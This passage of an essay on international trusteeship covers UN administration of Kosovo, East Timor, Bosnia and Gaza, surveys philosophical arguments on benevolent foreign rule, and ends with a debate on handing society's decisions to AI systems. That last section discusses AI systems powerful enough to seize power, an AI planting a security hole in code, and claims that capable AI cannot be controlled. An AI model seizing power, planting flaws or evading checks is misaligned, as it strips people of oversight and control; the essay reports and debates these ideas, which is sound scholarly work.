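3. freedom of movement;
4. the return of refugees and the rights of minorities;
5. the economy;
6. property rights;
7. dialogue with the Serbian government;
8. the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former rebels.

These standards were far more demanding than the conditions on which the League released Iraq in 1932. They included the treatment of minorities from the start, which mattered because Albanians had driven out or frightened away a large part of the Serb and Roma population after Serbia withdrew. But UNMIK still ran the police and the courts, so Kosovo's elected politicians had to meet standards that depended partly on UNMIK's own work. UNMIK also reported to the Security Council on their progress. No existing state had to meet such standards to keep its independence.

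In March 2004 Albanian media reported that Serbs had chased three boys into a river, where they drowned, but investigators found no evidence of a chase. Around 50,000 people took part in two days of riots in Kosovo. Nineteen people died and about 4,000, most of them Serbs, fled. Rioters burned hundreds of houses and some thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries. NATO had more than 17,000 troops in Kosovo, but in several places they failed to protect the people under attack.

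The riots hastened discussion of Kosovo's status, although under the plain meaning of the policy they should have delayed it, since Kosovo had failed on the point that mattered most. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat whom UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had asked for advice, reported that summer that "standards before status" lacked credibility. In a second report, in October 2005, he found uneven progress and grim relations between Albanians and Serbs. He still recommended talks on status, and the Security Council agreed. He thought there would never be a good moment for talks and that waiting would make things worse.

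In 2003, before the riots, Western governments had promised to review Kosovo's status in mid-2005 if it made enough progress. The riots made it too dangerous to keep that condition, so critics had a point when they said that the UN had rewarded violence. Eide's argument also applies beyond Kosovo. If people do not know what status they are preparing for, investors and refugees stay away and politicians cannot risk compromises, so making status depend on readiness helps to keep the territory unready.

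In 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence for Kosovo under international supervision. Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council. Kosovo declared independence anyway in February 2008, with American and much European support, and a foreign supervisor who could annul its laws stayed until 2012. Serbia still claims the territory. Resolution 1244 had set up the UN mission for an initial twelve months, to continue until the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could use its veto to prevent the mission from being ended.

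### East Timor: a vote first

Indonesia invaded the Portuguese colony of East Timor in 1975. Under a later agreement between Indonesia, Portugal and the UN, the East Timorese would vote on whether to accept autonomy within Indonesia, and if they refused, authority would pass to the UN while the territory moved to independence. Almost everyone who had registered voted in August 1999, and 78.5 per cent refused. Militias with Indonesian army support then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's buildings, and the Indonesian officials left.

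The UN administration in East Timor, UNTAET, had the same sweeping powers as UNMIK. Its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, at first gave the Timorese only an advisory council. They had just voted for independence, but foreigners ran their ministries. Xanana Gusmão, the leader of the independence movement, complained of international experts' obsession with standards. Under this pressure Vieira de Mello brought Timorese into a joint cabinet in 2000, and after elections in 2001 he appointed an entirely Timorese one. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002, with Gusmão as president.

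East Timor did not have to pass a test of readiness before independence, and in some respects it would probably have failed one. In 2006 a quarrel within the army led to fighting in which more than thirty people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. UNTAET had helped set up both the army and the police, and most observers thought it had done so in a hurry. Those who wanted a longer administration could fairly cite this. But the elected government itself asked foreign troops and police to return, and it had the power to send them away.

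### Bosnia: the High Representative

The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. At a conference in Bonn two years later, the Peace Implementation Council, a group of foreign governments that supervises the agreement, decided that he could also impose laws and dismiss officials. Bosnians have elected their own parliaments and presidents throughout. In one day in June 2004, the High Representative, the British politician Paddy Ashdown, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials and politicians because the Bosnian Serb authorities had failed to arrest men wanted for war crimes.

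Ashdown could make a case for this, because nationalist parties blocked almost every common institution, and High Representatives had used their powers to give Bosnia a shared currency, a flag and car number plates that did not show which community the driver came from. But the people he dismissed could not appeal. In 2005 the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, called this unacceptable. In 2006 Bosnia's constitutional court ruled that the state had to provide some remedy, and the next High Representative responded with an order that barred any court from reviewing his decisions.

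In 2008 the Peace Implementation Council set five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia must meet before international supervision ends. One objective is a settlement on the ownership of state property. One condition is that the Council judges the situation to be good enough, so Bosnia could meet every other requirement and the supervisors could still stay.

Disagreement between the Americans and Europeans has now put the office of High Representative in doubt. The German politician Christian Schmidt, who had used his powers to change the electoral rules, announced his resignation in May 2026. Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) attributes the resignation to pressure from the Trump administration, and Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) describes the deadlock over a successor. Schmidt's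 deputy, the American diplomat Louis Crishock, took over on 1 July for what was meant to be two weeks at most, according to Mavrak's *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a* (2026). Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reports that he was still acting High Representative at the end of October because the Peace Implementation Council had not agreed on a replacement. Russia had argued in July that the Dayton agreement does not provide for an acting High Representative.

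Bosnians disagree about the Office of the High Representative as much as foreigners do. In Krešić's *OHR treba završiti mandat u BiH* (2026), the main Bosnian Croat party said that the power to impose laws had been a chief source of instability, and that the country's peoples should take responsibility for their own decisions. The High Representative warns in the latest report to the Security Council that the Bosnian Serb authorities are moving towards separation. Katić writes in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* that France, Germany and Britain want to keep the office and its powers, and most members of the Security Council backed it in October. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, under which one last High Representative would have a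 single task and a clear deadline.

Setting a deadline for ending international supervision of Bosnia after more than thirty years would probably carry some risk. But every year of supervision lets Bosnian politicians leave an unpopular compromise for the High Representative to impose and then campaign against it. Mill worried that subjects would stop thinking about public business because somebody else would decide it, and his worry fits Bosnia's politicians rather well.

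### Gaza under Resolution 2803

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 on 17 November 2025, five weeks after a ceasefire in the war between Israel and Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that governed Gaza. Thirteen members voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. The resolution endorses Trump's peace plan and welcomes a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, as a "transitional administration" for Gaza. The Board supervises a committee of Palestinian technocrats that is supposed to run daily services. The resolution also authorises an International Stabilization Force. The Board and the Force are authorised until the end of 2027 unless the Council extends their mandates.

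The resolution also sets a readiness test. The Board is to stay until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily" completed a programme of reform. Once that is done and rebuilding has advanced, conditions "may finally be in place" for a path to Palestinian self-determination and statehood. The resolution does not specify who decides whether the reforms are satisfactory. It requests that the Board report to the Security Council every six months, but the United States can veto any Council action against a board chaired by its own president.

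Hamas rejected the resolution as international guardianship. Russia's ambassador compared it to the British mandate for Palestine, which took no account of the Palestinians' own views, and China's ambassador objected that Palestinians were barely visible in the text. The membership of the Board's subordinate bodies gives this complaint some support. The Board of Peace's official page, *Gaza Executive Board*, lists fourteen people, among them ministers from Turkey and the Gulf, Tony Blair, Jared Kushner and an Israeli-Cypriot businessman, and describes none of them as Palestinian.

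Defenders of the plan, including the Palestinian Authority and several Arab governments, answered that it offered a way to stop the war, bring in aid and get Israeli troops out. The American ambassador said that a vote against it was a vote to return to war. Defenders could also point out that the plan has an end date, puts Palestinians in charge of daily services and mentions statehood, which Israel's government opposes. It is also hard to say who could have consented for Gaza, because neither Hamas nor the Palestinian Authority had faced a parliamentary election since 2006.

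A year later, the Board has little of an administration's power. In August 2026 it demanded that Israel stop attacks that were killing civilians, while Israeli ministers tried to end the whole project (Nerozzi, *Board of Peace demands Netanyahu cease Gaza attacks killing civilians*, 2026). Israel then rejected the Board's road map. The Board replied that the agreement was with Hamas and did not yet need Israel's acceptance (Nerozzi, *Board of Peace undeterred by Israel's rejection of peace plan*, 2026).

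Israel agreed to a first deployment of the stabilisation force only at the end of November. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's High Representative for Gaza, welcomed this and told the Security Council that Israel and Hamas were both to blame for the delays (Naharnet, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*, 2026). He warned that if the ceasefire collapsed there would be no plan to return to (Kossaify, *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*, 2026). The Board was still asking Israel to let Palestinian police recruits travel to Egypt for training and return (The Jerusalem Post, *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*). Mondoweiss, an outlet strongly critical of Israel, blames the delay on Israel's refusal to cooperate (*Trump’s Board of Peace claims Gaza plan is advancing*, 2026).

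The resolution authorises what can fairly be called a trusteeship. But the Board cannot yet protect the people it is supposed to govern or decide who enters their territory, so Palestinians in Gaza have given up control over their institutions without getting a trustee who can deliver the benefits.

### What makes some cases easier to defend

In *Whose Brother's Keeper?*, Pugh (2012) looked for criteria that would justify trusteeship after a war, using Kosovo and the Palestinian territories as cases. Four criteria seem to matter most in the administrations since 1999.

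| | Consent of the governed | Fixed end | Outside judge | Prior collapse of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | No vote, though most Albanians welcomed the UN | None | An ombudsperson, then an advisory panel | Yes, after Serbia withdrew |
| East Timor | A vote for independence, with UN rule as the agreed route | No date at first, but a known outcome | Reports to the Security Council | Yes, after the militias' violence |
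| Bosnia | Leaders signed at Dayton, but foreign governments added the main powers later | None | None with power over the High Representative | Yes in 1995, much less so since |
| Gaza | No vote, and Hamas refused | End of 2027, renewable | Reports to a Council where the US has a veto | Yes, though Hamas still had armed men and Israel still had troops there |

Collapse of order is the easiest criterion to meet and the weakest. It can justify outsiders in taking over, since somebody has to run the hospitals, but it doesn't establish how long they may stay, and it justifies less as they restore order. In Bosnia, little of that justification remained by the time Ashdown was dismissing elected politicians.

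East Timor's greatest advantage was its people's consent, given in the 1999 vote for independence. The vote gave the UN a purpose the Timorese had chosen, and it gave Gusmão the standing to complain when Vieira de Mello kept too much power. It also settled the outcome, so the UN only had to organise elections and leave, without certifying that the Timorese were ready. A fixed date for independence can also remove the need to judge readiness, as it did in Italian-run Somaliland, which became independent in 1960, but only if the trustee cannot extend the date alone.

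None of the four administrations had an outside judge who could overrule it at the request of the people it governed. Greed cannot fully explain this failure, because governments that had little to gain from these territories designed all four administrations, and two were under the UN itself. Fearon and Laitin's point about volunteers explains part of it, and in Kosovo and Bosnia the administrators themselves removed or blocked a check on their power once it began to constrain them.

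## Is foreign rule wrong even when it is benevolent?

Critics of real trustees could usually point to faults such as money leaving the country, a massacre or the lack of a court to hear complaints. To test whether foreign rule is wrong in itself, philosophers imagine a foreign power without these faults. It takes over a country without asking the people, but it protects everyone's basic rights, exploits nobody, shows no contempt and governs better than the people would govern themselves. If its rule is still wrong, the slogan that good government is no substitute for self-government holds on its intrinsic reading; otherwise, the case against empire depends on how empires behave.

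Benevolent foreign rule can take two forms. In a dependency, the foreign power makes the laws and the people have no vote on them. In an annexation, the foreign power absorbs the country and gives everyone there the same vote and rights as its own citizens. Most philosophers who have worked on these questions have grounds to object to dependency, but they disagree about annexation.

Benevolent foreign rule can reveal only a wrong present in all colonial rule, which need not be the worst wrong. The people of Leopold's Congo, for example, would have had worse complaints than their lack of a say in government. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argue that the fundamental wrong of colonialism is that it denies autonomy to the colonised, and that earlier writers misdescribed this wrong. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, a reply to them, argues that those writers were asking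 a separate question, namely what is wrong with colonialism as such.

### An association nobody agreed to

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. She assumes that colonialism is wrong and tries to explain why without relying on national culture or on a people's right to its land. She distrusts arguments from land because defenders of colonisation used them too. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, for instance, held that hunting peoples occupied more land than they needed, so settlers could lawfully take some of it.

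Ypi starts instead from Immanuel Kant, who thought that foreigners may visit a country and propose trade or common institutions, but may not force either on their hosts. She adds that the terms can be unfair both in how the parties make the rules and in what the rules contain. A benevolent coloniser may write excellent rules, but it has still imposed them. She compares it to parents who force their daughter to marry a drunk and a bully, then regret it, end the marriage and force her to marry a richer and kinder man. The second husband is better, but she had no say in either marriage.

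Ypi's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the quality of a government settles whether foreign rule is wrong, but it is limited. She allows that better rules might make up for the wrong of imposing them, so she shows at most that the benevolent coloniser wrongs the people, not that it must leave.

Ypi's account also has to explain why ordinary states are different, since hardly anyone consents to the state they are born in. She compares citizens to children, who will one day help run the household, and colonised people to a bride forced into marriage. She thinks the injustice can end if the laws come to reflect the will of the people who suffered it. In her view, France no longer wrongs Martinique, whose people are full French citizens, but the old wrong continues in some independent African states because they still depend so heavily on France.

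In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), Laura Valentini doubts that colonialism involves a distinctive procedural wrong. She imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada, governing it justly and giving every Canadian an equal vote, and asks who would have a complaint.

Lack of individual consent is not enough to make foreign rule wrong. If a foreign power ruled Canada benevolently, it might seem to wrong each Canadian, because none of them consented. But most Swedes never consented to the government of Sweden, and a policeman who stops an attacker does nothing wrong, though the attacker never agreed to be policed. If the complaint is instead that the laws do not follow each person's will, every outvoted minority in a democracy can make it too.

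The wronged party might instead be Canada as a collective with a will of its own. Valentini replies that groups matter morally only because of what they do for the legitimate interests of individuals. A tyrannical state may object strongly to a takeover that its subjects would welcome, and nobody owes that objection any respect.

This leaves her with two possibilities. One is that nothing is wrong with the Swedish takeover, and people feel otherwise because real takeovers are violent and have shaped their intuitions. The other is that taking over a reasonably just country does wrong its members, perhaps because ignoring the rules by which they decide things together is disrespectful, much as jumping a queue is in Britain. But colonialism in general would not involve this wrong, because in her view many colonised societies were not reasonably just. She adds that their colonisers were not either.

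Valentini's argument is strong against the idea that every individual must consent. Her last step, that injustice at home cancels a people's claim against a takeover, is weaker. If it were right, Britain and nearly every other country in the nineteenth century would have had no such claim. People who live under a bad ruler may also want to replace him themselves. Valentini does not defend the dependency, since she holds that any government, foreign or domestic, wrongs people when it denies them equal status.

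### Seeing institutions as one's own

Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, thinks foreign rule involves a wrong of its own, even when the government is good. People are "takers" of their institutions, who benefit from courts and clinics, but they are also "makers", who work together to keep them going. A theory that counts only the benefits gives no reason to object to a well-run colony.

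A theory based only on voting rights also fails to explain what is wrong with annexation. Stilz imagines that France had annexed Libya in 2011, governed it justly and given every Libyan a vote in French elections. A referendum across the combined territory would not help Libyans who wanted independence, because the French would outvote them by more than ten to one. She also cites Ireland, which elected members to the British Parliament for over a century, and Algeria, where France gave all adult Algerians the vote in the 1950s. Many people in both countries still wanted to leave.

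Stilz concludes that a state rules a population legitimately if it protects basic rights and most of the people affirm their part in it. Affirming requires less than consenting and doesn't require agreement with particular policies. Stilz says she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them all to appoint the candidate Stilz herself preferred. Some people may not care in this way. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his tie to the state with his tie to a life insurance company, and such a person would lose nothing in a just annexation.

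In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Stilz uses occupied Germany as a test case. The Allies had destroyed the Nazi government in a just war, so there was no legitimate German state for them to displace. They also had some reason to doubt that Germans were ready to govern themselves. In surveys the American military government took in its zone between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of respondents said Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out.

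Suppose that in 1949 the United States had made its zone of Germany an American state, with seats in Congress and full constitutional rights, instead of accepting a new West German state. Most of the usual objections to empire would not have applied, but Stilz thinks the Germans would still have had a claim to a political community of their own. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she makes the same point against theories that base a state's right to rule only on the justice of its institutions. Such theories seem to allow a just state to keep territory that it occupies after a just war.

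Stilz thinks outsiders may rule a people provisionally if that people cannot yet sustain institutions that protect basic rights, but they must make the transition as short as they can. She argues that a coloniser must not judge its own subjects' capacity. Ideally, an impartial international body would make that judgement and run the transitional government. This is trusteeship with the accountability premise as a strict condition. Even the occupation of Germany did not meet that condition, because the occupying powers decided for themselves when to hand over power.

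In Stilz's theory, whether foreign rule is wrong depends largely on how its subjects feel about it. If a benevolent empire won them over, they would have no complaint. Stilz accepts this and gives the example of Hawaii, where American planters overthrew the monarchy in 1893 and more than nine in ten voters chose statehood in 1959, though the ballot did not offer independence. She requires that people be free to speak and organise before their approval counts. This rules out the crudest manipulation, but it does not fully deal with a ruler who runs the schools for two generations and can shape the opinions that later count as approval.

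Another difficulty is deciding who "the people" are. David Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* (2016), argues that theories like Stilz's must give one of two answers. If a shared culture makes a group a people, the theory is a form of nationalism, which Stilz wants to avoid. If the members' own attitudes make the group a people, the theory is a form of voluntarism, and it becomes hard to say why any dissatisfied group should stay in its state. Stilz replies that a group needs a territory, representative institutions and the capacity to govern decently. These conditions exclude scattered anarchists, but they would not have excluded Bavaria, whose parliament voted against the West German constitution in May 1949. Miller thinks such theorists should make some concessions to nationalism.

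A people that governs itself badly also harms some of its own members, who may have had little say. Stilz argues that legitimate states have a right to do wrong. Wellman (2021), in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, concedes that outsiders should not interfere when an individual merely behaves less well than he might, but denies that this protection covers acts that violate other people's rights. His objection also applies to Nkrumah's right to misgovern, because misgovernment usually involves some members of a people harming others.

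### Whose decisions they are

Massimo Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, explains the wrong through the idea of authorship. A political community governs itself, he argues, only if it meets two conditions:

- The agency condition: its members act together as a group, for example by voting, paying taxes and working with officials.
- The authorship condition: the group's decisions come from its members and not from outsiders.

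A colonised people usually still meets the agency condition. It keeps its own institutions, but the foreign ruler decides what they do. Renzo compares such a people to someone under hypnosis, who acts on another person's decisions. An annexed people is more like someone in a coma, because it no longer exists as a separate group that could decide anything. Both are wronged, but he thinks only the first is colonised. Local councils do not solve the problem if a governor still helps to make the laws, because the people are then at best joint authors.

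Colonial rule also takes legal rights away from a country. The law gives the coloniser authority over the colony, so the colony loses its right to demand that foreign control stop. It also cannot make treaties. A foreign government that bribed or blackmailed a president might control his country just as thoroughly, but the country would keep its right to demand that this stop.

Renzo can explain why good results do not cancel the wrong of foreign rule. If an outsider forced Renzo and his wife to raise their children exactly as Renzo favoured, the outsider would still wrong him, because he wants the couple to decide together. The example also shows who is wronged in the Swedish takeover. To wrong a family is to wrong its members, and Renzo thinks the same is true of a people. He reports that van Wietmarschen, in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018), also thinks Valentini offers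 a false choice between individuals and the collective.

Renzo argues that colonisers wronged even the many peoples who had no control over their own tyrants, and so seemed to have no authorship to lose, just as a second hypnotist who takes over from the first still wrongs the victim. This is the best available answer to Valentini's point about unjust societies, since the members keep their interest in deciding together even while a tyrant prevents it.

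The comparison with hypnosis is also less convincing because Indians in 1930 knew exactly who made their laws and had a national congress in which they argued about what to do instead. But they lacked the power to carry out their decisions, which makes them more like prisoners than people under hypnosis. The line between colony and annexation is also hard to draw in practice. Renzo treats Algeria as a colonial case, though it was legally part of France. He says he is describing central features and expects borderline cases.

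### The kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom describes the prisoner's complaint better. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, at will and without having to take the other's interests and opinions into account. The slave with a gentle master, an example that critics of empire also used, is therefore still unfree.

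Interference is not always domination, however. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key that night and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on terms that the drinker set and can change. Law can be like this if the people who live under it control it. They must share that control equally, and the government must not be able to ignore it. As a test, Pettit suggests that people should be able to regard a decision that goes against them as bad luck rather than the work of a will set against them or people like them.

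Elections are not enough to pass this test, because a majority can dominate a minority. So Pettit also requires that people can contest decisions, which takes three things:

1. Officials must give public reasons for what they decide, so that there is something to challenge.
2. People of every kind need a channel through which to challenge it.
3. Some body must hear the challenge fairly and be able to change the decision.

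On Pettit's account, even benevolent foreign rule is wrong, however well it treats people. He quotes the English radical Joseph Priestley, who wrote in 1769 that if Parliament could make the American colonists pay one penny, it could make them pay their last. On this view, the limits on petitions to the League of Nations were more than an administrative flaw, because they left the power of the state governing the mandate largely unchecked.

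A trustee that accepted a free press and a court with power to overrule it would dominate its subjects less. But Pettit requires that the subjects control the government, so these checks alone would not end the domination. If the subjects could also dismiss the trustee, it would be closer to an employee. A defender of trusteeship who relies on the accountability premise must therefore either accept some domination or demand so much accountability that very little of trusteeship remains.

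Annexation with equal votes is a closer case. Six million Libyans in a French state could lose every vote that mattered to them, and if the rest of the electorate regularly voted as a bloc, they could not put it down to bad luck. They would need guarantees such as regional self-government. (Robert Sparrow has since applied Pettit's argument to rule by benevolent AI.)

Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has identified the wrong complaint. If being able to interfere with someone is enough to dominate them, then your neighbours dominate you, since they could always gang up on you. The state can restrain them, but the state consists of people too. Pettit can reply that a crowd with no plan is not an agent with power over anyone, though this reply is weaker where a majority is already organised.

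In two articles called "Rule Over None" (2014) and in *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be one another's social inferiors. Political decisions are final and hard to escape, so people with more opportunity than others to influence them rank above the rest. An equal vote matters mainly because equal opportunity prevents this ranking. Its practical benefit to the voter can't be the main reason, because a single vote almost never changes a result.

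This argument gives a clear objection to colonial rule. In 1930 a clerk in Leeds had a tiny share of power over the government of India, while the ablest lawyer in Bombay had none over the government of Britain. The clerk ranked above the lawyer whether he wished Indians well or never thought about them. Because this inequality doesn't depend on contempt, the objection applies even to a courteous coloniser.

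Kolodny's principle gives much weaker grounds for objecting to annexation, since equal votes would remove the difference in rank between individual Swedes and Canadians. It also has an odd implication when an absolute monarch rules two peoples, one of them conquered. Both have a complaint against the monarch, but because neither people ranks above the other, the conquered people has no further complaint about foreign rule.

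### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The test case grants that the foreign power knows better. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) takes apart the step from there to a right to rule. The argument for rule by the wise runs as follows:

1. There are better and worse answers to political questions.
2. Some people know these answers better than others do.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

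Estlund accepts the first step and is willing to grant the second, but he rejects the third. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A defender of trusteeship who has proved the capacity and benefit premises still has to answer that question.

In Estlund's view, a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one. Any selection of the wise as rulers will fail this test. Even if an empire chose its officials by a fair and difficult examination, and those who passed were more capable, a reasonable subject could still suspect that people with that kind of education share an unnoticed bias. Giving everyone a vote avoids the problem because it does not rank anyone.

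Estlund's argument depends on who counts as "qualified". An imperial official could restore Mill's exception for "barbarians" by declaring that their objections are unreasonable. Estlund can answer that reasonable people would also reject this declaration, but the official will call them unreasonable as well.

Estlund also allows for authority without actual consent. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger says he does not accept her authority. Estlund argues that he is under her authority anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse it. Outsiders who step in after a government collapses could make a similar argument, though only until order returns.

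Robert Dahl, the American political scientist, called rule by a qualified minority "guardianship" and considered it the most serious rival to democracy. *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) includes a dialogue in which Aristos defends guardianship against Demos. Guardians would have to know what is good for people, want to bring it about and have the technical skill to do so. Dahl doubted that the same people would have all three qualities; an expert on missiles, for example, has no special knowledge of how many deaths are worth risking to deter a war.

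Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving it up. A patient may follow a doctor's advice for years and still decide when to stop, so trusting a doctor is no precedent for accepting a ruler whom people cannot dismiss. Dahl presumed that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless someone can clearly show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the guardian. Little of this directly counts against foreign rule in the test case, which assumes that the foreign power already has the qualities Dahl doubted. But it does show how hard it would be for anyone, including the ruler, to know that they were in the test case. Mill had raised a similar doubt about whether a good despot could know enough.

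### If authority depends on results

Richard Arneson, the leading defender of the opposing view, thinks this search for an intrinsic wrong is a mistake. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to political power, because it is power over other people. Parents' authority over a child is justified only so far as it serves the child. Voting also helps to coerce others, so the right to vote needs a similar justification. He concludes that power should go to whoever would use it best over the long run, judged mainly by how well they would protect people's basic rights. Arneson thinks this standard usually favours democracy, but only because of the results democracy produces.

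Arneson must accept that the benevolent empire does nothing wrong in either version of the test case, and that its subjects would have no right to expel it if their own government would protect people's rights less well. His view applies to rich countries too, so if Denmark would govern the United States better than Americans do, Americans have no objection in principle to Danish rule. Arneson can reply that resentment, lost political experience and the danger that the ruler will change all count as results, so a real takeover would almost never be justified. But the American objection would then depend on these side effects, and most Americans would probably say that it doesn't.

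His position is stronger than this example suggests. Suppose that ten thousand more children would die each year under self-government than under the foreign power. These children did not choose self-government and gain nothing from it. Anyone who says that self-government matters in itself has to say whether it matters enough to outweigh their deaths, and most philosophers who defend it do not claim that it does. Stilz puts basic rights ahead of affirmation when the two conflict, Renzo protects only reasonably just communities, and Ypi allows that gains may outweigh the wrong.

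The remaining dispute is over a people who would govern themselves tolerably, but less well than the foreigners would. Arneson's view is harder to believe in this case, because under it a people cannot reject foreign rule on the grounds that their own government is good enough and they want to keep it.

In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan holds that a state is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights and respects them in the process, even if it is not the best government available. He treats secession as a remedy for grave and persistent injustice, so a people has no right to break up a legitimate state just because it wants its own state.

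Stilz objects that a reformed empire could meet this standard, and its subjects would then have no claim to leave. Buchanan has two replies. First, a state created by unjustly destroying a legitimate one is not itself legitimate, which rules out the Swedish takeover of Canada. Second, where a country has the institutions for democratic authorisation, its government must use them, which rules out a permanent dependency in most places. As Stilz points out, the first reply may not help peoples whose earlier governments did not protect rights by modern standards, or who were conquered before 1945, the cut-off Buchanan suggests. Buchanan must still accept the annexation of a country that has no legitimate state, followed by equal rights and votes, as in the case of the imaginary American state in southern Germany.

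### What consent or a time limit would change

A people might agree to foreign rule, as the East Timorese in effect did for a transition in 1999. Valentini describes a slave who freely agreed to serve a kind master. Many would still object to the relationship because the master makes all the decisions afterwards. Under several of these theories, it therefore matters whether the people can withdraw their consent or, where there is a time limit, whether the ruler can extend it.

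Not all of these philosophers discussed this exact case, so some of the verdicts in the table apply their principles to it.

| | Dependency without votes | Annexation with equal votes | Does consent change the verdict? | Does a time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypi | Wrong | Wrong when imposed, but the wrong can lapse | Yes, if it is free and the terms are equal | No, though benefits may outweigh the wrong |
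| Valentini | Wrong, as unequal status is at home | Wrong at most if the country was reasonably just | Yes for annexation, no for unequal status | No |
| Stilz | Wrong if most people do not affirm it | The same | Lasting affirmation does, under free conditions | Yes, if the people cannot yet protect basic rights and an impartial body judges |
| Renzo | Wrong, because outsiders make the decisions | Wrong, because the community ceases to exist | Probably, if the people can withdraw it | Not while the rule lasts |
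| Pettit | Wrong, because it is domination | Wrong if the annexed people cannot effectively contest decisions | Only if the people can withdraw it | It limits the domination if the ruler cannot extend it |
| Kolodny | Wrong, because it makes the subjects inferiors | Little lasting objection | Only if the people keep final control | It shortens the inferiority |
| Estlund | Wrong, because knowledge is not authority | Wrong unless the reasons are acceptable to all qualified views | Usually | Yes, in an emergency when refusal would be wrong |
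| Dahl | Wrong unless the ruler proves the people incompetent | Democratic principles alone do not settle boundaries | Yes, if the people only delegate power | No |
| Arneson | Not wrong if the results are best | Not wrong if the results are best | Only through its effect on results | No, and a fixed end may do harm |
| Buchanan | Acceptable only where democratic institutions are not yet possible | Acceptable unless it destroyed a legitimate state | Yes, a legitimate state may agree to merge | It can help to justify a transition without elections |

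## The case for handing government to benevolent AI, and its critics

To test their principles, philosophers imagined a ruler that governs people better than they would govern themselves. By 2026 some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence expected to create such a ruler, and they were arguing in public about whether it should rule. They call the proposal handover, or handoff, meaning the deliberate transfer of a society's most important decisions from people to AI systems. Most of them have in mind superintelligent systems, which would far exceed humans at almost every kind of thinking. Critics call support for the proposal "handoverism".

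### Trust and decisions

People can trust AI systems, let them make decisions, or do both. Trust here means putting the systems in a position to do people great harm and relying on them not to do it. The systems are also making the decisions when a human still signs everything but in practice approves whatever they recommend.

People commonly hand over both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of her code, and could not find a security hole if it planted one, has handed over trust. If she also accepts every design it suggests after a glance, she has handed over decisions. On the largest scale, a society has handed over trust once its AI systems could seize power if they tried. It has handed over decisions once those systems set its overall direction.

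An AI system could be honest and obedient but have the wrong priorities for running a country. A charity's board might likewise trust a candidate for chief executive never to lie to it or resist dismissal, but still reject him because he would take the charity in a direction it does not want. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" can ensure that humans make every important decision, but the government could still be relying on AI systems powerful enough to overthrow it.

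The line between relying on AI and handing power to it is not sharp. A president who makes every decision himself, but bases his decisions on briefings written by an AI system, may have handed over more than he thinks. The employees of any large company could ruin it if they all acted together, though few people would say that its shareholders live at their mercy. Laws, rival employers and the difficulty of organising a conspiracy protect the shareholders. Whether people who rely on AI systems would be at their mercy largely depends on whether similar checks would work on those systems.

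Some people favour handover because they see no way to avoid it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that refusing to defer to AI systems becomes less competitive and less feasible as they improve, and that people cannot control sufficiently capable systems anyway. It proposes letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions, starting when they are only slightly more capable than the work requires. Someone who regrets handover could accept this plan as the least bad option. Other writers think handover would be good.

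### Adelstein's case for better rulers

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that in the best future humans would no longer make most high-stakes decisions. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Adelstein expects AI systems to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped human character without regard for morality, but developers can aim at morality directly, so he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or honest a system could become. He already finds AI models nicer and more reflective than people, and suspects that if Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Intelligence would matter because a far more advanced civilisation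 would face harder problems, such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them in competition, and speed would matter because technology might change too fast for any human to think the decisions through.

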